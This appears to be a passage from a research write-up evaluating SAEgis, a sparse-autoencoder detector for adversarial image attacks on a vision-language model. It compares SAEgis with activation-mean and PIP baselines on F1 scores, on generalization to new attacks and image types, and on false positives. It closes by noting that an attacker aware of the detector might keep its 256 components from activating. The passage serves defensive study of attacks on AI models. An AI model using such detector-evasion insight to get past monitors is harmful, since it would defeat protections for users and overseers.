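The main comparison method averages the model's ordinary activations separately for clean and attacked images, then checks which average a new activation resembles more. Another, PIP, gives the model an irrelevant question and classifies the model's attention pattern. The table gives average F1 scores from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much the score changed when the method was trained on one attack and tested on two others.

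| Method | Familiar images and attacks | New kinds of image | Change with new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | −40.9 |
| Ordinary activations, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 | +0.4 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | −4.7 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 93.7 | 88.4 | −36.3 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 | +0.1 |

For unfamiliar attacks, using several layers matters much more than using an SAE. SAEgis and the method based on ordinary activations both missed many of the new attacks with one layer, but did as well as on familiar attacks with three. The first layer of the vision encoder was particularly useful, probably because it responds to fine textures that the attacks have in common. The test is narrow, though, because the two new attacks are closely related, with nearly the same top components in the layers that were compared.

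The SAE has a clear advantage on new kinds of image, such as medical scans after learning from ordinary photographs. However, part of this advantage may come from the threshold. When the methods learned from medical scans and were tested on photographs, the version with ordinary activations detected every image altered by one type of attack, but also flagged 77 of 100 clean images. SAEgis detected every attacked image too and flagged 19 clean ones, still far more than the intended 2%. Clean images are easy to collect, so a fairer comparison would reset both thresholds on a few clean photographs before testing.

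The reconstruction error did not help detect attacks, because it was almost the same for clean and attacked images. This fits the earlier result that an SAE trained on ordinary images can describe many attacked ones. SAEgis detects a different pattern of active components, which doesn't require knowing what they represent. The experiments don't include harmless noise, which might activate the same components, or an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to keep those 256 components from activating.
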